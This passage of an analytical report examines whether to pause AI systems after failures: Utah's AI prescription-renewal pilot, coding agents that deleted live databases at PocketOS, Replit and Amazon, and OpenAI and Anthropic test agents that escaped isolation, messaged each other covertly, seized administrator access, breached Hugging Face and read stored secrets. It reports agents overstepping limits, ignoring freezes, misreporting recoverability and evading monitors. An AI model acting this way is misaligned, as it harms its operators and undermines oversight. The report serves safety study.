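The board also wrote that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to consult medical professionals. The directors replied that the state has no financial interest in the outcome. This is fair as far as the state is concerned, but it doesn't address Doctronic, which charges for renewals, employs the physicians who check them and plans to expand to other states. Officials can also want a program to succeed for reasons other than money. The Utah Department of Commerce had presented the pilot as a national first in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The office that negotiated the agreement then decided whether to suspend it, an arrangement that Staw's experiments on escalation give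 reason to avoid.

The directors refused mainly because the pilot was still in Phase One, in which a licensed physician reviewed every refill decision. They wrote that because of this review, the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care." The board didn't mention the review in its letter, cite a particular error, or say what the state would have to show before restarting the program, and these omissions made it easier for the directors to refuse.

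The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, shared the board's unease. In June, it and its Utah chapter wrote to the board, urging it to push for strong safeguards.

### What the agreement figures measure

In May, the state released results from the pilot's first five months. They come from Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician didn't approve a renewal, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

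Doctronic has publicly cited 97% agreement with human doctors, according to Nonalgorithmic. That count is generous because only renewals that the first physician rejected got a second opinion, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The 91% figure is a better guide to how often a physician agrees with the system.

Physicians disagree with one another about routine renewals, so there is no reason to expect them to agree with the AI 100% of the time. *Healthcare AI*, an undated State of Utah presentation to the board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the system's safety depends on the worst few disagreements, and an agreement rate gives a quibble about timing the same weight as a renewal that could cause a stroke.

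In the other 28% of cases, the AI did not find renewal appropriate. The physicians thought it was right to escalate in 69% of these and overly cautious in 31%. State officials told the board that this caution was good. Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, since an unnecessary escalation takes time and may lead some people to give up. But the reviews so far cover only the cautious version, so if Doctronic makes the AI more permissive, physicians should restart their count of reviewed cases, just as Waymo's miles with old software weren't evidence that the new release was safe.

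Less favorable figures came out on October 22, when KUER, a public radio station, published data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained and that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of KUER's report, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. Thirteen of the reviewed renewals raised safety concerns on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI.

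The completion rate of about 26% and the approval rate of 72% seem inconsistent, probably because they measure different things. Some patients may have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list, and the 72% may cover only requests on which the AI reached a decision. Without a count of requests at each stage, it is impossible to tell how many people the system turned away for good reasons.

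The 13 cases matter more for safety. The company reports no adverse events, which is consistent with the 13 cases if physicians stopped those renewals before they reached a pharmacy. Some of them may have been near misses, but the published account doesn't give the drugs involved or how serious the concerns were.

### How long the state's main reason holds

Given what the state knew in April, its refusal to suspend the pilot was reasonable. Physician review was a strong reason to continue, because a mistake by the AI could reach a pharmacy only if a physician also missed it. This made the system much like the hospital's drafting tool. The AI completed fewer than 70 renewals a month on average, so a pause of a few weeks would have inconvenienced few people and protected few. It would also have cut off the comparisons between the AI and physicians that the state needs to judge Phase Two.

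However, the claim that the program was operating "safely" went further than the evidence. The reviewing physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could miss the same problems it did. If a patient didn't mention a new kidney problem and the AI had no access to their records, the physician might not learn of it either. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, noted that public materials don't show that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes, and that rules "cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

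Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted much of this in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), two weeks after the refusal. It described a full medical record as a clinical narrative and the Surescripts data as "a fill record". It also acknowledged that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats. But it argued that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A covering clinician may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill, such as a 30-day supply, without asking the prescriber. The office was describing how many renewals actually happen, whereas the board had described how a physician ought to handle one. If the office is right about ordinary practice, the AI backed by a physician may well have met the usual standard, though that standard is lower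 than patients might assume.

The main problem is that the state's reason no longer applies in Phase Two, when a physician still reads every decision but the patient may already have collected the pills. A few days' delay in catching a mistake will rarely matter for many of the drugs on the list, such as a cholesterol tablet, but a mistake with a blood thinner could matter the same day. The remaining protection depends on how quickly the physician reads the case, and the directors promised only that review would come "soon after" the prescription.

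In Phase Three, most renewals get no physician review. If the 13 cases came from about 600 reviewed renewals, the rate would be roughly 22 per 1,000. In Phase One, physicians would see all 22 before the pharmacy did. In Phase Three, reviewers who sampled 5–10% of renewals would see one or two of them, after the pharmacy did. This is a rough illustration, because the exact number of reviewed renewals isn't public, Doctronic may since have fixed whatever caused the 13 disagreements, and physicians might have misjudged some of them. But it shows that the record from Phase One is weak evidence of safety in Phase Three, when most renewals will no longer have a physician to stop them. Even 250 cases without a problem could not rule out a rare but dangerous error.

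Some safeguards would remain. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic physician. Patients can ask for a human review at any point, and Doctronic has a language model check every conversation. These help, but none replaces a physician who knows the patient. A pharmacist may have only dispensing records, patients rarely know which blood test they are missing, and the language model may be missing the same information as the AI it checks.

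Accountability also weakens as physicians withdraw. The state agreed not to discipline a clinician just for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI handled. That is fair to a clinician who had no part in the decision, but it also means a prescription can carry the name of someone who never read it. A patient or pharmacist could easily assume from the name that a clinician had read the prescription.

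### Changes made without a suspension

The state changed the pilot sooner than its letter to the board suggested it would. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly criticized the inclusion of several drugs on the list. In its memo of May 6, the AI office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, along with similar drugs. The presentation to the board lists one drug as removed, presumably flecainide. The restriction was sensible, but it doesn't reflect well on the review before launch, in which experts took several risky drugs off the list but left this one on.

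The office also proposed stricter rules for drugs that stayed:

- Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting drugs and planned operations, and any "yes" would go to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90, and recent laboratory results would have to be on file.
- The AI could not renew short courses of steroids on its own, and patients on long-term prednisone would have to see a physician at day 60 and then every three months.
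- Patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

These proposals seem inconsistent with another passage of the same memo, where the office defended the drug list by saying that it excluded drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. If chlorthalidone needs a blood test, the list included at least one such drug. The presentation mentions only a "clarification of process on certain drugs", so it isn't clear how many of the proposed rules the state adopted in full.

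The office considered three options for medical records. The strictest would have allowed a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's records or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. The loosest was to change nothing. The office recommended a middle option, in which Doctronic urges patients on their first or second visit to let it retrieve their records or to accept the video appointment, and notes the reason if they decline. The office was concerned about access, citing an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. These adults are among the people the pilot could help most.

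That is a serious reason not to demand records from everyone. But the office also argued that the strict option would add little safety, partly because physicians were reviewing every renewal in Phase One. It had made the same argument against suspension, but the argument is weaker here because the record rule could easily outlast Phase One and will matter most once physicians stop reading every case. The office could have accepted the softer rule for Phase One and required records or an appointment for at least the riskier drugs from Phase Two onward.

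The third change was outside validation of Doctronic's data. Before the board's letter, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had criticized the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since begun an independent evaluation and put Mello on its advisory group for AI in health care. As of the autumn, ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing the figures, according to Nonalgorithmic. This is a clear improvement on review by the company's own physicians. It would be more useful still if the volunteers could check a sample of renewals against the patients' full medical records, to see what the AI and the first reviewers had missed.

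The presentation also lists updates to Doctronic's terms of service to clarify liability. The office had objected to a clause in which the company said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, published at the end of August, still described terms that limit damages and require patients to go to arbitration, though it may have been based on an earlier version of the terms.

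The pilot continued despite the board's request for a suspension, but the board did get much of what it had complained it lacked. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that the office and the board had set up a joint working group. The state has also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 proposals for new pilots.

### The decision about Phase Two

The pilot was still in Phase One about seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare, and it is unclear whether it has since moved to Phase Two. If the threshold were 250 patients in total, the pilot would probably have reached it by September, given the 2,317 requests. Either the state counts cases by drug class or it has kept physicians in place longer than the contract required. Either would be more cautious than the contract's wording. The directors wrote in April that Phase Two would begin only after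 the pilot had shown "consistent safety" in Phase One, which suggests they treat 250 as a minimum.

The original 12 months ended in late October 2026. The contract allows one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still running in November, but the state doesn't appear to have announced the terms for continuing it.

Utah expanded the wider program in October, adding outside evaluators and pilots in areas such as acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four companies, Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Like Doctronic's pilot, Legion's covers prescription renewals and starts with a physician reviewing the first 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The state's handling of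 Doctronic's move to Phase Two could therefore become a precedent for other pilots.

The state could make the move to Phase Two much easier to defend by publishing a pass mark first. A class of drugs might pass if outside physicians with access to full records found no potentially serious error in a set number of renewals handled by the version of the AI that will run in Phase Two. Common, low-risk drugs such as allergy tablets could then move ahead while physicians kept approving every blood thinner renewal. If a class failed, the state would only have to keep physicians approving its renewals.

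## Companies whose coding agents deleted their data

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their businesses. The agent didn't need anyone's approval to do this. PocketOS got the data back two days later, and its founder kept using AI agents. The investor Jason Lemkin also kept using them after an agent deleted his database in 2025, as did Amazon after one of its agents caused an outage. In each case, someone changed what the agent could do or who had to check it.

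### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with login details. It responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data.

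The agent deleted the volume using a token, a kind of password for software, that it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also gave full control of the company's Railway account. The volume held the live database, and the backups were stored with it, so a single command deleted both in nine seconds.

The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

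Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of events such as hardware failure (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had restored the data, which took 30 minutes once the company's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with him (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). The lasting harm was therefore a weekend of disruption for PocketOS and its customers. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) classes the event as an incident because it directly harmed them. It was also a near miss, because PocketOS could have permanently lost three months of bookings.

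Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Railway says customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required. Both may have a point, because Railway's narrower tokens limit where a program can act, and Crane also wanted limits on what it can do there.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the command would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything it has done. The more useful fact is that PocketOS had written rules against destructive commands and they didn't stop the agent. Crane concluded that such rules are only advice, and that limits have to be enforced through the tokens and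 the systems that carry out commands.

Three days after his post, Crane told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would use it every day. He also said he had thought PocketOS was protected.

### Lemkin's trial of Replit

Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app on Replit by telling an AI agent what he wanted. The agent then deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent told him the data could not be recovered, but he got it back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a way to roll back changes.

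"I will never trust Replit again," Lemkin wrote on July 18, according to NDTV. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", offered a refund and promised a review of what had gone wrong. He said Replit had started separating development databases from live ones. Lemkin replied the same day: "Mega improvements - love it!" SFist (2025) reported that by July 22 he was saying he was no fan of the company but would keep using the app, first of all because he knew it. He later described building more than ten live apps this way in 125 days, and SaaStr says people have used them over 750,000 times.

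Staying with a familiar tool can be escalation of commitment, but it can also be sensible, since learning another tool takes time and the new one may have the same fault. Praising a fix on the day the vendor announced it is harder to defend, because no one could have tested it properly yet. SaaStr's own advice was more cautious, recommending such tools for prototypes and non-critical apps, and traditional methods for systems a business depends on.

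Replit's fix, separating the test and live databases, was a good one, though. Before the deletion, Lemkin's test version and his live app had shared one database, which he hadn't realized. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. Changes to the database's structure still reach the live version when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags those that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. A careless user can still lose data this way, for example by failing to confirm that a column was renamed. SaaStr complained that no vibe coding platform could enforce a true freeze, but that matters less with separate databases, because an agent that ignores a freeze can damage only the test data.

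### Amazon adds reviewers

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a system that shows customers their spending. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours, according to four people quoted in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.

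In its February 2026 statement, Amazon blamed "user error", meaning a role with overly broad permissions. It stressed that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. But it also said it had introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems. This is the firmest evidence that Amazon added review instead of stopping, because the company confirmed it while disputing much of the rest of the story. The Stack noted, though, that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

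The evidence from March is weaker. Amazon's shopping site had four serious outages in a week, one lasting about six hours. A briefing note quoted in the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing this requirement. It says only one outage involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. However, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's report of an internal document in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon evidently wanted more checking, but it isn't clear what rule, if any, it adopted.

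Amazon's revised guidance still tells employees to embrace AI while recognizing when it doesn't help, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

A second reviewer might well have questioned a plan to delete a working system. But review takes people, and Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* objected that Amazon had been laying off thousands of them. The company cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Many of those who left in October were middle managers, so it is hard to know how many potential reviewers Amazon lost. The greater risk is probably that reviewers approve changes faster as agents produce more of them, like the doctor who has already signed 400 correct lists.

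### Dividing the blame

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of 487 events, attributes failures like these to the combination of a model's behavior with the passwords, tools and authority that people have given it. This is true of PocketOS, where any of four companies could have prevented the damage.

| Company | Its part in the deletion | What would have helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, which made the model | The model chose a deletion nobody had asked for | A model that reliably stops and asks |
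| Cursor, which made the tool | Its guardrails did not block the command | A block that doesn't rely on the model's obedience |
| Railway, which hosted the data | It deleted live data at once, without confirmation | A delay, and backups stored elsewhere |
| PocketOS, the customer | It kept a powerful token where the agent could read it, and had no recent copy elsewhere | A narrower token and its own backup |

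Crane mainly blamed Cursor and Railway. Cooper spoke of a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything, although he also had the problem on Railway's side fixed within days. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the outage partly to a decision to give the agent access to the live system. That is a little unfair, because Crane says he didn't know what the token could do. But Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so PocketOS could have known it needed another copy.

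How much each company is to blame matters for compensation, and Crane had contacted lawyers, but it does little to help PocketOS decide whether to let an agent work on its code the following Monday. Crane's post called for five changes, all of which were up to vendors and outside his control. He could have removed the token and copied the database to another company's servers himself, probably within a day. He later went through the agent's log in public in what ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?* calls a "blameless postmortem", a review that looks for causes instead of culprits. Such a review is more useful than assigning blame when deciding what to change.

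Replit supplied the agent, the database and the hosting, so it had no other company to blame. That is probably one reason it delivered its apology and its fix together so quickly. PocketOS relied on several suppliers, and Railway's repair did not change how Cursor's agent behaves when it has a token for another service.

Amazon uses and sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the engineer. Its argument that the same thing could happen with any tool is partly right and a good reason to tighten permissions for everyone. But permissions that are safe for an experienced engineer may be unsafe for an agent that is quicker to delete things. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It could support this by publishing the number of destructive actions per thousand tasks for agents and engineers with the same permissions.

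### When changing the permissions is enough

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a catalog of 199 agent incidents, suggests that access is often a large part of the problem. In 27 incidents, an agent could take a high-impact action without the confirmation or limit a person would have faced, and in 25 it acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database. The catalog also includes 77 incidents without an attacker in the first ten months of 2026, up from 13 in all of 2025. Some of this increase presumably comes from wider use of agents, so it doesn't show that each agent has become more dangerous.

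If excess access caused the error, it makes sense to keep the agent and remove the access, because this works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. Stopping the agent but leaving the token in place would have left PocketOS exposed to the next faulty script or careless employee. However, it is hard to know what access an agent has. PocketOS never decided that its agent could delete the live database, but an agent running on a developer's computer has the permissions of every token it can read there. To test whether an agent will use a token it finds, a company could leave a dummy token in an unrelated file and give the agent a task that a login error blocks.

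Backups are a good reason to continue a pilot only if the customer knows they exist and has practiced restoring them. PocketOS didn't know about Railway's disaster backups, so from its point of view the rescue was luck. Railway had advertised a 48-hour grace period for deletions in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, but the route the agent used didn't have one. Railway has since added it there, and its staff wrote in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* that they were separating backups from volumes. The grace period helps, but a deletion made on a Friday afternoon would still become permanent before Monday morning.

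In May 2026, another Railway customer, a children's science education business, asked for the same help as PocketOS after a command wiped its bookings and financial records. The accepted answer in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that Railway could not help, because the command had emptied the database but left the volume intact. Railway's safeguards covered only the deletion of the volume. The customer had no backups of its own and was trying to reconstruct the data from what remained on the server.

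The thread doesn't mention an AI agent, but agents run similar commands. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose agents twice deleted tables from live systems. Both were temporary tables that a developer had meant to rebuild, so no live data was lost and the organization didn't treat the deletions as security incidents. But the agents could have deleted any table they could reach. Carrying on unchanged in that situation means relying on luck, because the important tables were safe only because no task had yet led an agent to them.

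Even perfect backups can't reverse some losses. Railway could restore PocketOS's bookings, but the rental firms had already gone Saturday morning without them. If PocketOS had served hospitals, someone could have been injured during the 30 hours without records. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* also includes coding agents that posted internal screenshots to public websites, and a backup can't make those private again.

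By these standards, Lemkin had the best case for continuing once the databases were separate, because the agent could no longer change live data directly. Amazon's case depends on how carefully its reviewers read. Crane was right not to give up on coding agents over one deletion, but PocketOS should have suspended them on any computer that held a token for its live systems. It could have restarted them after removing those tokens and restoring the whole database once from a copy that neither the agent nor Railway could delete. That might have taken a few days, during which its developers could have written code themselves or used an agent on a computer with no access to customers' data.

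## OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke test limits

PocketOS depended on other companies to change the model, the coding tool and the hosting. OpenAI and Anthropic make their own models and run many of the tests themselves, so they can usually stop a test without asking anyone or letting down a customer. But on June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after colleagues had traced suspicious activity to it. Two weeks later, agents in new runs of the same test broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then found that its own models had reached systems they shouldn't have, and both companies paused parts of their training.

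### Restoring access to a long-running model

OpenAI was more careful in another case, when it allowed limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods and monitored what the model did. This was close to a pilot, since OpenAI wanted to learn from limited use before expanding access. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model did things that earlier tests had not revealed. Once, it was told to post a research result only in an internal chat channel, but it got around the limits on its environment and submitted the result to a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already used the result in their own work.

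OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it until the user reviews it. It then replayed "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, by July 20, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

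OpenAI suspended use of the model and tested its safeguards before resuming, which is more than Baltimore County required of its gun detector. But OpenAI didn't publish how many situations it replayed or how many unwanted actions the safeguards missed. If it replayed 20 serious failures, a monitor that misses one serious action in ten would still have about a 12% chance of catching all 20. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model didn't always repeat its earlier behavior when replayed, so some replays may not have tested the monitor.

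The replayed cases were also the kind of failure that had prompted the new safeguards. A good result on them was necessary, but the model had originally failed in ways nobody had thought to test, and replaying old failures can't measure how well a monitor will catch new ones.

OpenAI's severity ratings are debatable too. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every program the model was allowed to stop on one machine, but it timed out and did no damage. OpenAI may be right that the severity was low, since the command could have affected only that machine, but it was luck that the command timed out, and a safeguard can't depend on that. In another case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing workspaces, and failed. OpenAI rated these actions itself while wanting to keep using the model, much as Doctronic rated its own AI's disagreements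 with physicians. It could have asked outsiders to rate the missed actions by the harm they could have done, without telling them what depended on the answer.

The evidence was probably good enough for OpenAI to let staff use the model again under monitoring, since the company could pause access again within minutes if something went wrong. The same evidence would be weak support for a wider release. OpenAI has continued to tune the monitor to interrupt people less often, and it would need to repeat the replay after each substantial change.

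### The test that staff allowed to continue

OpenAI has not said whether the long-running model was also the main model in the Hugging Face breach. They were probably different models, because OpenAI announced in May that the long-running model had solved a famous mathematical problem, while the main model in the breach came from training runs that OpenAI began in May and June.

The first warnings came from training runs. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents that should have worked separately leaving each other messages, and some reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On June 27, a security tool flagged activity in the company's research systems. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, a test of how well models can hack, and found agents exchanging messages there as well, according to OpenAI's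 technical report. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

The agents carried on for another week. Late on July 4 they overloaded and crashed an internal software service. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weakness they had found and revoked the agents' credentials. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. By July 8 agents had reached the internet again through another route, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

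The leaders in charge of the response on July 5 did not know that the agents had been exchanging messages, or did not grasp what it meant. The internal team had seen the exchanges in May, and responders had seen them in June. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing its process and had not explained why the information didn't reach the leaders. This looks more like the evening before the Challenger launch, when the people who made the final decision had not heard the engineers' objections, than like normalization of deviance, in which leaders receive warnings and get used to them.

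The missing information also affected the fix. The leaders saw a security flaw in a software service, so they had it repaired. If they had known that agents in several runs had been looking for ways around their limits since May, they might have realized that the agents would look for another flaw.

### Judging the decisions of June 27 and July 7

Condemning the on-call staff because of what happened two weeks later would be outcome bias. A test of hacking ability is designed to produce suspicious activity, so a security team that stopped every such test at the first alert would never complete one. As far as the staff knew, the activity was inside OpenAI's own systems and had hurt nobody.

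But they had more information than the alert. Responders had found that the agents were using an internal service to communicate and move around the network, which had nothing to do with the task. Stopping would also have caused little disruption, because OpenAI could repeat the test later and no customer was waiting for the result. Waymo, by contrast, had passengers to consider when it refused to halt its cars. Pausing for a day or two on June 27 would have been the better decision given the information available, though it might not have prevented the breach if OpenAI had then restarted with the same narrow fix.

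The restart on July 7 is harder to defend. It came two days after OpenAI discovered that an internal system had been compromised, and by then responders had evidence that the compromise was at the administrator level. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. A sensible condition for restarting would have been to run a small version of the test with the monitors for several days, with no connection to any shared service.

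OpenAI admitted part of this. It wrote in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." In the summary published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which concedes a mistake rather than just a possibility. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported more bluntly that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. Hindsight only partly excuses OpenAI, because on June 27 staff considered whether to stop the evaluation.

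OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had broken in, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. A security alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19 led OpenAI to its own agents. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, and in the meantime agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords, that OpenAI had stored for its own systems.

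OpenAI took longer still to stop all use of the models. Its staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on July 29 they found another version in use and shut it down too. An organization that may need to suspend a system quickly should know in advance everywhere the system is running.

### What the two companies paused

OpenAI's disclosure of the breach prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were in a partner's test environment and were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, although they did. Anthropic said that neither it nor the partner had known about the connection, and that checking it before the tests or watching the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner.

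The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then reported 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Seventeen of the actions involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, and the institute was lucky that someone outside the test noticed and rejected it. Investigators found no real-world harm.

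Both companies then paused some of their work. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The table is based on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Company | What it paused | For how long | What came before the restart |
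| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Varied, with many still paused on August 18 | A review of each kind of work, and stronger isolation for some |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger security, simulated attacks on the research systems and wider monitoring |
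| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Not stated | New practices for testing partners, such as checking isolation before every test |
| Anthropic | Its own cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | "Briefly" | A monitor that blocks escape attempts, and stronger isolation for high-risk tests |
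| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some | A similar monitor, plus manual review or an updated monitor for those still paused |

The pauses stopped only part of each company's AI development. OpenAI continued other research and its work on products, and Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August. Restarting one kind of work at a time is sensible because a company can resume safe work before the most dangerous work is ready to restart. It also makes "pause" hard to interpret, since nobody outside the companies knows what share of their work stopped.

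OpenAI has been inconsistent about whether it paused because of the Hugging Face breach. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Its other reason was Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the breach but appeared to have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Forlini reports that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point. But a spokesperson later told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release was late partly "because everything was paused after Hugging Face." Both reasons may be true. If the breach was the main one, OpenAI was improvising after an accident. If Astra was, OpenAI was following a stopping rule it had already written, which would be better evidence that it will also stop next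 time.

### The largest run

OpenAI said on August 18, and again on August 26, that its largest planned training run would stay on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they behave as intended. It restarted the run on August 28 and announced this on September 1, along with some test results. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that had played a small part in the breach, went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests when its normal safeguards were off, while Astra did so in none.

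That is a large improvement, and the simulation was relevant to what had gone wrong. But OpenAI designed the test itself and had not published a passing threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether a 5% result would have delayed the restart. The run was also meant to produce future versions of Astra, which may behave differently from the one OpenAI tested. OpenAI plans to keep testing its models throughout training.

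Anthropic's figures suggest that training alone won't solve the problem soon. According to eWeek, the company found that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. Simulations like these may create situations that are unusually likely to prompt harmful actions, so the rate in normal use should be much lower. Still, a company with such results needs effective isolation and monitoring.

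### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's most useful change may be its rule for handling alerts. The company now aims for its monitoring system to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

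Under the new rule, staff would need proof that they could safely continue, whereas on June 27 they needed a reason to stop. The rule would also have helped on July 19, when agents read the stored secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI says it has also clarified who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, which should help an on-call employee who is reluctant to interrupt a senior colleague's experiment at the weekend.

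The rule has weak points. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI still relies on people to carry it out. It is working on a system that would stop an evaluation if nobody answers the page. People can also be too quick to dismiss a warning. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments, so the environments stayed in use too long. It is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. OpenAI could have someone with no stake in the experiment recheck a sample of the alerts its teams dismiss.

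The rule also depends on the monitor detecting the problem. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident closely and improving its monitoring. Monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so managers will be tempted to cut it back after a few months without an incident.

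### Anthropic's other pauses

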